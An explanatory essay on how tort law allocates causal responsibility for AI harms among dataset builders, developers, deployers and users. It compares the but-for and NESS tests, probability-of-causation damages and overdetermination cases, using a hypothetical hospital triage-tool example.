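# Dividing Causal Responsibility for AI Harms Among Dataset Builders, Developers, Deployers and Users

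## The parties behind an AI harm and the questions the law asks about them

An AI harm is an injury or loss in which an AI system played a part, such as when a hospital tool misses a dangerous illness or a driverless car runs into a barrier. Several people and organisations have usually contributed to it. Somebody collected and labelled the training data, somebody else built the model, an organisation put it into service, and a person acted on its output or failed to act. Tort law, the part of civil law that makes wrongdoers compensate the people they injure, has to decide which of these contributions count as causes, which causes bring liability, and how the liable parties divide the compensation between them. Criminal law also has to settle causation and its limits, but to decide on punishment rather than compensation.

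No legal system treats AI as a legal person, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out, so an AI system cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and any claim has to trace its behaviour back to people or institutions. Few such claims have reached judgment. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how existing private law applies to AI harms that nobody intended. They wrote this Legal Statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. It does not bind any court, though courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Other countries and individual American states have their own rules, so the same case can be decided differently elsewhere.

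### Who contributes, and what each of them knows

The chain begins with the dataset builder, a person or body that collects, labels or supplies the data used to train or adapt a system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives Scale AI and Mercor as examples. Several bodies may share this work, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists the creators, aggregators and hosts of data as separate roles. Dataset builders control which records are included and how each is labelled, but they often know little about which products will use models trained on their data.

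A developer trains, adapts or supplies the model or system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but do not know how their customers will use them. A fine-tuner, a firm that trains a finished model further for a narrower job, may come between the original developer and the organisation that finally uses the system. The fine-tuner is also a developer of the resulting version, and may inherit faults it has no way to detect.

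The EU's AI Act handles this situation by moving duties from one firm to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes over the duties of the "provider", the Act's word for the developer. The original provider loses that status for the system but must tell its successor about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Breaching one of these regulatory duties does not in itself determine who must compensate an injured person.

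The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own service or decisions, such as a hospital, a bank or a haulage company. It picks the product, chooses its settings and decides how far its staff may rely on the output. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Reed and colleagues instead use "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts a model, and call the hospital or bank a "user".

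Here the user is the individual who instructs the system or acts on its output, such as a doctor, a loan officer or a member of the public typing a question. Users know best what they are relying on the system for, and so what will happen if it fails. They and many of the organisations that employ them see little of what happened before the system reached them, although *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that large business customers can have real influence over model suppliers. The person harmed may be the user or someone who had no say in the system's use. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved.

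One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. It is therefore safer to ask which role a company was acting in when it did the thing complained of than to ask what kind of company it is.

Knowledge also gets lost between the roles. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm using AI may be unaware of a risk that arose earlier in the chain. The supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality; it may not know that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only from the way two suppliers' technologies interact, and stay hidden until the system is in use. They therefore argue that regulators should not place every obligation on one party, which would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control, though they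 would keep the firm that uses the AI as the main responsible actor. They are writing about regulation, which must set out each party's duties in advance. A tort court rules after the injury and can hold several parties liable for it, so it has less need to pick one. It still needs to know what each party did, and that information tends to be spread along the chain.

### Four senses of "responsible"

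People who argue about who was responsible for an accident often use the word in different senses. Porter and colleagues distinguish four, building on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. Anything that is a cause of an event is causally responsible for it, even if it is not the only cause or the most important one, so a storm or an AI system can be causally responsible. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's job of testing a product before release. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation. Moral responsibility has two layers, attributability and accountability. An outcome is morally attributable to someone who caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That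 person is also morally accountable, and so deserves blame, if their conduct fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another.

Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both liability and moral attributability. Liability also requires a legal duty, and moral accountability requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient. They illustrate this with a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, in which several seafarers die. The crewless ship's remote operator sees the danger but loses the connection before sending a command, and the on-board system fails to identify the other vessel in time because its cameras are crusted with salt. The operator's failure to send the command is one cause of the collision, but it is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no way of sending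 it. Poor maintenance of the cameras can be attributed to the owner, who could have foreseen the effect of the salt.

Distinguishing causation from liability is useful in practice. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame and liability. If causing something is only one condition of being liable for it, investigators can list causes without accusing anybody. The distinction also helps with what the literature calls a "liability sink", a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation and risks bearing all the liability because the nearest human is the easiest to sue. The clinician's conduct may be a cause of the harm without being the only cause or the one that most deserves a sanction.

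Vicarious liability qualifies this scheme, because it can make an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer has done nothing wrong itself. Someone must still have caused the harm, but a different party may have to pay for it.

### Four questions, in order

Lawyers divide the question of responsibility into four narrower ones. The order matters because a party ruled out at one stage does not face the next.

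The first question is whether the party's conduct was a factual cause of the injury. Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without that conduct (the but-for test). Porter and colleagues prefer the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The answer at this stage does not depend on whether the conduct was morally wrong or how large a part it played.

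Almost every event has a vast number of factual causes, and the law excludes most of them from liability through a limit called proximate cause. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), this limit in American law excludes a defendant whose connection with the injury is too remote or too hard to foresee.

If two or more parties remain, the third question is what share of responsibility each bears. Causation is a yes-or-no question, so it cannot set percentages alone, and the law needs another basis for them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the American Restatement, an influential summary of the common law that courts may follow, under which shares depend on the nature of each person's conduct and its causal relationship to the harm. A statute can also set the basis. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026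 law on automated decisions, which bases developers' and deployers' shares on their relative fault. That law applies this rule only in certain actions under the state's antidiscrimination law and would not help a patient with a physical injury.

The last question is who pays. What each party pays can differ a good deal from its share of responsibility, because a company may be insolvent, or the law may let the injured person collect everything from one defendant and leave that defendant to recover what it can from the others. A defendant may also be liable for another party's fault because of its relationship with the injured person. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) takes an example from the English Legal Statement in which an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. Because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust itself undertook to provide,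 its duty is non-delegable, and it cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault.

### Negligence, strict liability and proof

Causation alone rarely makes anyone liable. The claimant also needs a legal ground for the claim, which in common-law countries such as England and the United States is usually negligence. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind within the duty's scope. The defendant must take reasonable care, which courts judge by what a sensible person in the same line of work would have done. Choi suggests that an American court might expect an AI modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but compare someone who cleans training data only to a high school or college graduate. The same mistake could then be a breach by a developer but not by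 a dataset builder. For English law, Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises the Legal Statement's view that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. On the same view, the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses.

Strict liability does without the breach. The claimant must still prove causation, and in product cases a defect, but need not show that anybody was careless. Whether it covers AI depends heavily on the place:

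- In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, as its text on EUR-Lex shows, and DataGuidance (2024) notes that it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* adds that makers of defective components can be liable too. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having written it fully into national law.
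- In England, strict product liability currently reaches AI inside a physical product such as a robot. Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to qualify, and that the Law Commission intends to review the point.
- In the United States, Choi finds that most product liability law has drifted back towards asking what was reasonable, and that it remains doubtful whether a continually updated AI service is a product at all. Herbosch argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, a category in which American law traditionally does not ask how careful the maker was.

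The standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a court requires. An American civil claimant must show that the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. English civil courts apply the same standard, called the balance of probabilities. In a criminal trial in either country, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that wins a civil claim may be far too weak for a conviction. The likelihood that a civil claim is true is different from the defendant's share of responsibility. A claimant who shows a 60 percent likelihood that a defendant's negligence caused the injury has ordinarily proved causation, and the court does not reduce the damages to 60 percent to reflect the remaining doubt.

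### The triage example

The triage example is hypothetical and does not describe any real hospital, product or lawsuit. Its numbers are round only to keep the arithmetic easy.

A hospital uses an AI tool that gives each arriving patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. One patient is seriously ill, and the correct score is 70. Two separate faults each lower the score by 12 points, whether or not the other is present, so the tool shows 46. In most real models, the effects of two faults would not be so neatly separate.

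| Party | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | Mislabelled training data | Took 12 points off the score |
| Developer | Released an update without testing it | Took another 12 points off the score |
| Hospital, as deployer | Raised the alert threshold from the recommended 50 to 60 | The tool alerts staff only at 60 or above |
| Clinician, as user | Discharged the patient without reading the chart | The patient went home untreated |

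No alert comes. The clinician, a hospital employee, could have learned of the danger from the patient's chart. Either reading the chart or receiving an alert would have led to treatment, and treatment at that point would have prevented the injury. The patient suffers a $1,000,000 loss from an indivisible injury, meaning one that nobody can split into parts caused by different parties.

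## Testing whether the harm would have happened anyway

The injured patient in the triage example can point to four careless parties, but must also show that a particular party's carelessness made a difference. Courts normally decide this with the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant test in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and Slaw's *Clements' Conundrums (Coda)* (2012) gives it as the basic rule for negligence claims in Canada.

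### Four steps

*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) divides the test into four steps. The court first identifies the injury, then the allegedly careless conduct. Next, it imagines that the defendant had corrected that conduct just enough to make it careful, with nothing else changed. Finally, it asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury.

Two of Robertson's examples illustrate the third step. A man who hurts himself by misusing a product, and sues because it carried no warning, will probably lose if he admits that he would not have read one. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian may argue that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed. The jury then asks what would have happened if he had made the same journey at a safe speed, not if he had stayed at home.

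The classic example of a failure of proof is the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night watchmen came to a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea. The duty doctor did not see them and told a nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died about five hours later of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had breached its duty, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died even if he had been admitted. According to the Law Gazette, the judge concluded that staff could not have given him the antidote in time. By the same reasoning, a careless developer whose AI tool wrongly sends a patient home owes nothing for the patient's death if no available treatment would have prevented it.

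The first step, naming the injury, can matter just as much. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, the trial judge found that a hospital had negligently delayed a patient's treatment, but that the patient had not proved the delay caused his complications. The judge awarded him $2,000 for the extra suffering before the operation. The Court of Appeal disagreed about causation, and the judge then raised the award to $60,000. The Privy Council dismissed the hospital board's appeal. Similarly, a patient whose treatment was delayed by an AI tool may be able to prove that the delay caused some hours of pain, but not that it caused the illness that followed.

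### Choosing the baseline

The test compares what happened with an imagined version of events, and there is often more than one version to choose from. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of a woman who took two aspirins. If she hadn't taken two, she might have taken none, or three, or a different painkiller, so the question of what the aspirins caused is precise only once somebody specifies the alternative. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI system's decision relative to a chosen default decision.

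For an AI product, the baseline might be no model at all, a properly tested model, or the same model with a warning. Causation is often easy to prove when the baseline is no model. In Choi's example, a fully autonomous car crashes into a highway barrier, and there is little doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. The no-model baseline suits a claim that a careful developer would not have released the system.

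Many claims are narrower. If the complaint is that the developer skipped its tests, the comparison is with a tested model. Choi notes that causation becomes harder to prove when a developer argues that more safety measures would not have prevented the injury. Because testing alone does not change a model, the claimant has to show that a test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have repaired it or held back the release. If the complaint is about a missing warning, the comparison is with the same model plus a warning, and the dispute is about whether anyone would have read the warning and acted on it.

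These baselines can give opposite answers on the same facts. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a tumour that the hospital's doctors would have spotted without it. Suppose also that no reasonable test would have revealed the weakness, and that the doctors would have ignored a warning. The tool is a cause of the missed diagnosis if the baseline is having no tool, but the lack of testing and the lack of a warning are not causes.

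Robertson's third step usually determines which baseline applies, because it corrects only the careless part of what the defendant did. In an English shipping case, *The Empire Jamaica*, the owners sent a ship to sea without properly licensed officers, and it collided with another vessel after the officer in charge fell asleep. He was generally competent, and a licence would not have kept him awake, so its absence made no difference. A developer who failed to obtain a required certificate could make the same argument if the certified model would have behaved identically. The argument might not always succeed, since courts apply this limit only occasionally and inconsistently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

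The baseline depends on what the court thinks a careful developer should have done, which is not purely a question of fact. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, similarly concludes that what counts as a "factual" cause is partly a legal matter, because courts drop the but-for test where it gives unacceptable answers. Claimants need to choose their accusation carefully, because it also determines what conduct they must show would have prevented the harm.

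The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* quotes the US Supreme Court's description of the method in an employment discrimination case: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Dawid and colleagues point out that the other things held fixed are events before the conduct or simultaneous with it, while later events may change in response. For example, if a developer had warned hospitals that its tool scored some patients too low, a hospital might have chosen a lower alert threshold. A court therefore needs evidence of how the people further down the chain would have reacted.

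### The but-for test in the triage example

To apply the test to the triage example, we assume that testing would have led the developer to repair the update, and that correcting one party's conduct would not have changed what the others did. Correcting either technical fault raises the tool's score by 12 points, from 46 to 58.

| Conduct corrected | Score | Threshold | Result | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
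| Dataset builder labels the data correctly | 58 | 60 | No alert, patient injured | No |
| Developer tests and repairs the update | 58 | 60 | No alert, patient injured | No |
| Hospital keeps the recommended threshold | 46 | 50 | No alert, patient injured | No |
| Clinician reads the chart | 46 | 60 | Patient treated, no injury | Yes |

Of the four faults, only the clinician's omission passes the test. The hospital still has to pay, because it is vicariously liable for its employee. Robertson notes that courts treat an employer and employee as a unit in this situation and do not ask separately whether the employer caused the harm. The dataset builder and the developer escape liability, and the clinician becomes the "liability sink" that some writers on medical AI fear.

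This result is much less comfortable than the one in *Barnett*. Mr Barnett would have died even if the hospital had acted properly, whereas the triage patient would have received an alert and treatment if all three upstream parties had been careful. No single party's fault passes the but-for test because the other faults would still have prevented the alert. This problem is known as overdetermination, and courts and philosophers have developed other tests for it. The result also depends on the hospital's threshold. Had the hospital left it at 50, correcting either the data or the update would have raised the score to 58 and triggered an alert, so both technical faults would have been but-for causes. The dataset builder therefore avoids but-for causation only because of a hospital decision it probably knew nothing about.

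The same difficulty arises in software with several AI agents. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a way to record such systems so that investigators can replay an incident. It measures each agent's but-for effect by suppressing that agent and seeing how far the probability of harm falls. When the agents' contributions are redundant, each agent's but-for effect is close to zero.

### When the output varies by chance

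The triage tool gives a definite score, so we can say what would have happened without the fault. Many AI systems are less predictable. A chatbot may give dangerous advice in one conversation and sound advice in the next, and even a carefully built version would sometimes go wrong. Nobody can say for certain what the careful version would have told this claimant. But an expert can sometimes estimate how frequently harm occurs with and without the fault, often by replaying or retraining the model.

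Let p1 be the rate of harm with the fault and p0 the rate without it. The probability of causation is the probability that a person who suffered the harm with the fault present would have escaped it otherwise:

PC = (p1 − p0) / p1

If a faulty system harms 200 of 1,000 similar patients and a careful version would have harmed 50, the fault accounts for 150 of the 200 injuries. The probability that the fault caused any one patient's injury is therefore 75 percent, and the claim succeeds on the balance of probabilities. If the careful version would have harmed 120, the fault accounts for only 80 of the 200 injuries. The probability is then 40 percent, and the claim fails.

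Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the formula is exact only under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that the difference between the two rates is due entirely to the fault. This assumption would fail if, for instance, the faulty version happened to serve sicker patients. The second is "no prevention", meaning that the fault never saves anyone whom the careful version would have harmed.

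The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because retraining a model to remove one kind of error can introduce another. With injury rates of 20 and 12 percent, the 120 patients whom the careful version would have harmed might all be people the faulty version did not harm. In that extreme case, the fault caused all 200 injuries. Without the no-prevention assumption, the rates show only that the probability of causation is between 40 and 100 percent. The claimant still fails, but only because claimants bear the burden of proof. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against treating such figures as proof that the probability is below 50 percent. With rates of 20 and 5 percent, the range is 75 to 100 percent, so the claimant wins with or without the assumption.

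The formula gives a probability of causation above 50 percent whenever the fault more than doubles the risk, and English lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test. Guildhall Chambers, a set of English barristers, describes a bladder cancer case in which 70 percent of the claimant's total exposure came from work and the rest from smoking. The court inferred that he would probably not have developed the disease without the exposure at work. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the employer had raised a woman's total asbestos exposure by only 18 percent, which gives a probability of about 15 percent if risk rises in proportion to exposure. Her daughter won only because a special rule for mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer that killed her mother, makes anyone who materially increased the risk liable.

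Courts have also considered whether rates alone can be enough to establish causation. In the same case, Lord Phillips accepted that statistics may allow a court to infer causation where medical science cannot identify the mechanism. *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof* argues that the judge need only believe that causation is more likely than not, but that the weight of the evidence helps determine whether this belief is justified.

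The weight of such evidence depends partly on how much data there is. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument that the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio, not just the best estimate, should exceed 2. Suppose an expert runs each version of a system 40 times and finds eight harms with the fault and two without. The rates are 20 and 5 percent, a ratio of 4, but the lower end of the interval is only about 0.9. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, it rises to about 3.

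The probability of causation also depends on which group of patients the rates cover. Suppose the fault affects only scans from older machines, which half of the 1,000 patients had. The rates for those patients are 30 percent with the fault and 14 percent without it, while the rate for everyone else is 10 percent either way. The overall rates are still 20 and 12 percent. But an injured patient whose scan came from an older machine has a probability of causation of 53 percent and wins, while one whose scan came from a newer machine has a probability of zero and loses. Either side may therefore gain from calculating the rates for a narrower group.

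According to Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), the American *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* warns that the doubling rule is misleading when an exposure hastens a disease that would have occurred anyway. Schachtman Law replies that epidemiologists can compare rates within set periods. That seems a fair answer for AI harms if someone recorded when each harm occurred.

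### All or nothing across many victims

A court awards full damages if it finds causation more likely than not, and nothing otherwise. Lord Phillips acknowledged in *Sienkiewicz* that this rule makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for damage they did. Nobody can tell which has happened in a single accident, but the errors show up in the totals when one AI system serves thousands of people. Suppose that each injured patient in the two groups of 1,000 loses $100,000, and that the no-prevention assumption holds.

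| | Rates of 20% and 5% | Rates of 20% and 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients injured | 200 | 200 |
| Injuries the fault caused | 150 | 80 |
| Loss the fault caused | $15 million | $8 million |
| Damages, all or nothing | $20 million | $0 |
| Damages in proportion to probability | $15 million | $8 million |

The last row supports proportional damages. Each claimant receives 75 or 40 percent of the loss, and the defendant pays in total for the losses its fault caused. Under the ordinary rule, a developer whose fault raises the rate of harm from 12 to 20 percent pays nothing, no matter how many people use the product, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to repair the fault.

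The main objection comes from the view that tort law exists to put right a wrong that one person did to another. Robertson says causation is essential on this view but matters much less on the economic view, on which tort law promotes an efficient use of resources. In the second group, 120 people would receive money for injuries the defendant did not cause, and the 80 whom it did injure would receive less than half of their loss. But the ordinary rule already fully compensates 50 people in the first group whom the defendant did not injure, so this objection does not clearly favour that rule.

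Proportional damages are also harder to apply in practice because the court must settle on a specific probability, whereas the ordinary rule only requires it to decide whether the probability is above 50 percent. If the evidence supports nothing narrower than 40 to 100 percent, each award could be anything from $40,000 to $100,000. Weak claims would also become worth bringing. If courts used proportional damages only for claims below 50 percent and still awarded full damages for stronger ones, defendants in the two groups would pay $28 million for $23 million of harm. The proposal looks most attractive when one well-measured system has injured many similar people, and least attractive for a one-off accident.

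Courts can reach a similar result by treating the lost chance as the injury. Suppose that an AI tool delays a diagnosis, the patient's chance of survival falls from 45 to 20 percent, and the patient dies. The claim for the death fails because the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment. If the law allows damages for the lost chance, a court can subtract 20 from 45 and award 25 percent of the full loss, or $250,000 on a loss of $1,000,000. Proportional damages based on the probability of causation would be higher. The risk of death rose from 55 to 80 percent, so that probability is 25/80, or about 31 percent, and the award would be $312,500. The probability is higher because it is calculated only among patients who die, which leaves out the 20 percent who survive despite the delay.

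Supporters can argue that without such a rule, a hospital may treat its sickest patients carelessly without owing damages, since they would probably have died anyway. But applied consistently, the rule would also reduce some awards. If a patient died after a delay cut the chance of survival from 80 to 40 percent, the claim would ordinarily be worth the full $1,000,000, but it would be worth only $400,000 if the lost chance were the injury.

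Legal systems differ on whether a claimant can recover for losing a chance of a better outcome. The Law Gazette, citing the House of Lords' decision in *Hotson*, explains that a lost chance is not enough in English medical claims, and that the patient must show at least a 51 percent likelihood that proper care would have brought a better outcome. English claimants have had more success with lost-chance claims against other professionals. Singapore's Court of Appeal accepted in 2007 that a court might use a loss-of-chance analysis where the but-for test could not produce a just result. In the United States, Robertson reports, the Restatement takes no position on whether the theory is valid.

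## When several faults were each enough or only enough together

In the triage example, none of the three careless parties counted as a but-for cause, because each could point to what the others had done. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about fires, polluted streams and startled horses. Most of them rightly refused to conclude that nobody had caused the damage, although the but-for test cannot justify that result.

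### Two fires, and a fire that arrives too late

In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway* (1920), a railway company's fire joined another fire, and together they burned the claimant's property in Minnesota. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) notes that the railway was not a but-for cause, since the other fire would have done all the damage anyway. The court still held the railway liable. A Massachusetts court had also imposed liability in *Corey v Havener* (1902), where two noisy motorcycles passed a wagon on both sides at once and frightened the horse.

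These are cases of overdetermination, in which more faults were present than were needed to cause the harm. Suppose an insurer's AI tool refuses to pay for urgent treatment if it finds either of two warning flags on a patient's file. A data supplier's labelling errors raise one false flag, a software firm's faulty update raises another, and the tool reads both at the same time. If only one mistake were corrected, the tool would still refuse to pay.

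Timing can change which fault caused the harm. If the other fire had burned the house down before the railway's fire arrived, the railway's fire would have had nothing left to destroy. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm before another can. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of a victim who drinks a lethal poison but dies when somebody beheads her before it takes effect, so only the beheading caused her death. Similarly, suppose a sales firm and a billing firm each run a badly configured AI agent with access to the same customer database. The sales agent deletes the database at 2:00, and the billing agent tries to delete it at 2:05, when it is already gone.

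Under the but-for test, nothing counts as a cause in either situation. Most people would say that both fires burned the house but that only the sales agent destroyed the database, so a better test must distinguish the two situations. The sales firm might still have an argument about damages if the later threat had been innocent, such as a failing disk. Wright and Puppe treat the fact that the victim would have been no better off without the defendant's act as a separate limit on liability rather than a reason to deny causation.

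Some faults are too small to cause the harm alone. In *Warren v Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners discharged sewage and other waste into a creek, and the stench made the claimant's land useless. The court described each owner's discharge as "merely nominal", but held that all of them had caused the injury. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm. The triage example is closer to this case than to the two fires, because none of the three upstream faults could have prevented the alert on its own.

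Lawyers have tried to keep the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. If two fires destroy a house and leave a particular pattern of debris, the house would not have burned in exactly that way without both fires. Similarly, a lawyer could describe the triage patient as someone sent home "with a score of 46", which would make both technical faults but-for causes. Wright and Puppe object that this can turn anything into a cause of a death, even the victim's hat, if the description of the death includes it.

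Another repair, which German lawyers call the formula of alternatives, is to imagine removing all the competing faults at once. This gives the right answer for the two fires but the wrong one for the two agents. The database would have survived if neither agent had tried to delete it, so the billing agent would count as a cause of a deletion it never carried out.

### The NESS test as a procedure

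H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basic idea of the NESS test in 1959. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the American law professor Richard Wright developed it into the form that lawyers now discuss. His *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) traces the test to the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Hume argued that we never observe causation directly but infer it from regular patterns of events. Mill added that several sets of conditions may each be enough for the same result, even on a single occasion.

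Under the test, conduct is a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. This can be applied in four steps:

1. List the conditions that actually existed, including ordinary background conditions.
2. Choose a set of them that was enough to produce the harm, whatever the conditions outside the set.
3. Take the conduct in question out of the set.
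4. Check whether the remaining conditions are still enough. If they are not, the conduct was a cause. If they are, try another set, and rule the conduct out only when no set works.

The second step distinguishes this test from the but-for test because it lets us leave out a competing fault that really happened. To test the railway's fire in *Anderson*, we can choose a set that contains that fire, the fuel in its path and the oxygen in the air, but not the other fire. That set was enough to burn the property, but the fuel and oxygen alone were not, so the railway's fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire.

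A fire that arrives after the house has burned down fails the test, because it could have burned the house only if the house were still standing. For the same reason, the billing agent did not cause the loss of the database.

The but-for test is a special case of the NESS test. The two agree when only one set of conditions would have been sufficient for the harm, or when the conduct belongs to every sufficient set.

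### All four parties in the triage example

The background conditions in the triage example include the patient's illness, a treatment that would have worked and staff who respond to alerts. The clinician's failure to read the chart must be in every sufficient set, because reading it would have led to treatment. The remaining step is to find which upstream faults were enough to prevent the alert.

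The patient's correct score was 20 points above the recommended threshold, so the alert would be missed only if faults used up more than those 20 points. The two technical faults used up 12 points each, and the raised threshold used up 10. Any two of these faults were therefore enough to prevent the alert, but no single one was.

| Pair of faults in the set | Both present | First one removed | Second one removed |
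|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data and untested update | Score 46, threshold 50: no alert | Score 58, threshold 50: alert | Score 58, threshold 50: alert |
| Mislabelled data and raised threshold | Score 58, threshold 60: no alert | Score 70, threshold 60: alert | Score 58, threshold 50: alert |
| Untested update and raised threshold | Score 58, threshold 60: no alert | Score 70, threshold 60: alert | Score 58, threshold 50: alert |

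Each pair of faults, together with the clinician's omission and the background conditions, was enough to cause the injury. Both faults in a pair were needed for that pair to be enough. The dataset builder, the developer and the hospital therefore all caused the injury, as did the clinician.

The but-for test misses each fault's contribution because it considers only the full group of three, where the other two faults are enough to cause the harm. Under the NESS test, a careless party cannot escape responsibility just because somebody else committed an extra fault.

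The NESS test can still exclude people. If a translator had made mistakes in a user manual that nobody opened, none of these sets would need those mistakes to be sufficient. The NESS result also does not mean that all four parties are liable or that they bear equal shares. The clinician's omission belongs to every sufficient set, while each of the other faults belongs to only some, and certain formulas express this difference in numbers.

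### What courts use instead

Courts seldom go through these four steps. For most of the twentieth century, American courts often asked whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm when there were several causes. The first two Restatements, of 1934 and 1965, used this phrase, and Wright argues that it conflated whether the conduct contributed at all with whether it contributed enough to deserve liability. The phrase gives juries little help in deciding either question.

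The older Restatements included a rule for two sufficient causes, but it covered only forces that were "actively operating". Wright shows the weakness of this limit with a chain that can hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until the chain can hold only 150, and Carol, unaware of the rust, loads it with 220, breaking it at the rusty link. The rust was enough to break the chain under a full permitted load, and Carol's load would have broken even a sound chain. But rust is a passive condition, so under the rule neither Bob nor Carol caused the break. A hospital's threshold setting is also a passive condition.

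The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* dropped the phrase and made but-for causation the standard in section 26. According to Garmisa (2021), the Restatement's reasoning persuaded the highest court in Massachusetts to prefer the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Section 27 supplements that standard. If each of several acts would alone have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as one. Sebok (2024) describes this rule as siding firmly with *Anderson*, even where one of the two causes was innocent.

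Read literally, section 27 would not help the triage patient, because no upstream fault was enough alone. But its official comments discuss a case with the same structure as the triage example. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain road, and the force of any two is enough to send it over. The comments treat all three as causes. Wright and Puppe criticise this mismatch because they think the proper test appears only in the comments. An American lawyer acting for the patient would therefore want to rely on the comments, but a court is free to reject them.

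English courts ask whether the defendant made a "material contribution" to the injury. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. Lord Reid said that all the dust had caused the disease, and that any contribution too large to be negligible was material. *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) applied this approach to medical negligence. Miss Bailey was weakened both by a hospital's poor care after a gallstone procedure and by pancreatitis, for which nobody was to blame. She later choked on her own vomit, went into cardiac arrest and suffered brain damage. The judge could not find that proper care would have prevented this, but he held the hospital liable because its poor care had contributed materially to her weakness, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

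The approach does not cover faults that may have played no part in the harm. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a premature baby lost his sight after receiving too much oxygen, but four other conditions could each have caused the blindness by a different route. The House of Lords refused to treat the oxygen as a contributing cause because nobody had shown that it played any part. The triage faults look more like the dust in *Wardlaw*, since each used up part of the same 20-point margin. A claim would be closer to *Wilsher* if the tool had five unrelated defects and no expert could say which had affected this patient's score.

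It is also uncertain how far *Bailey* departs from the but-for test. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, the Privy Council said it did not. On its reading, the whole of Miss Bailey's weakness caused the harm, and the hospital had to take her as it found her, pancreatitis included, just as a defendant must take a victim with an unusually thin skull. That reading would help the triage patient much less, because removing any one upstream fault would still not have produced an alert.

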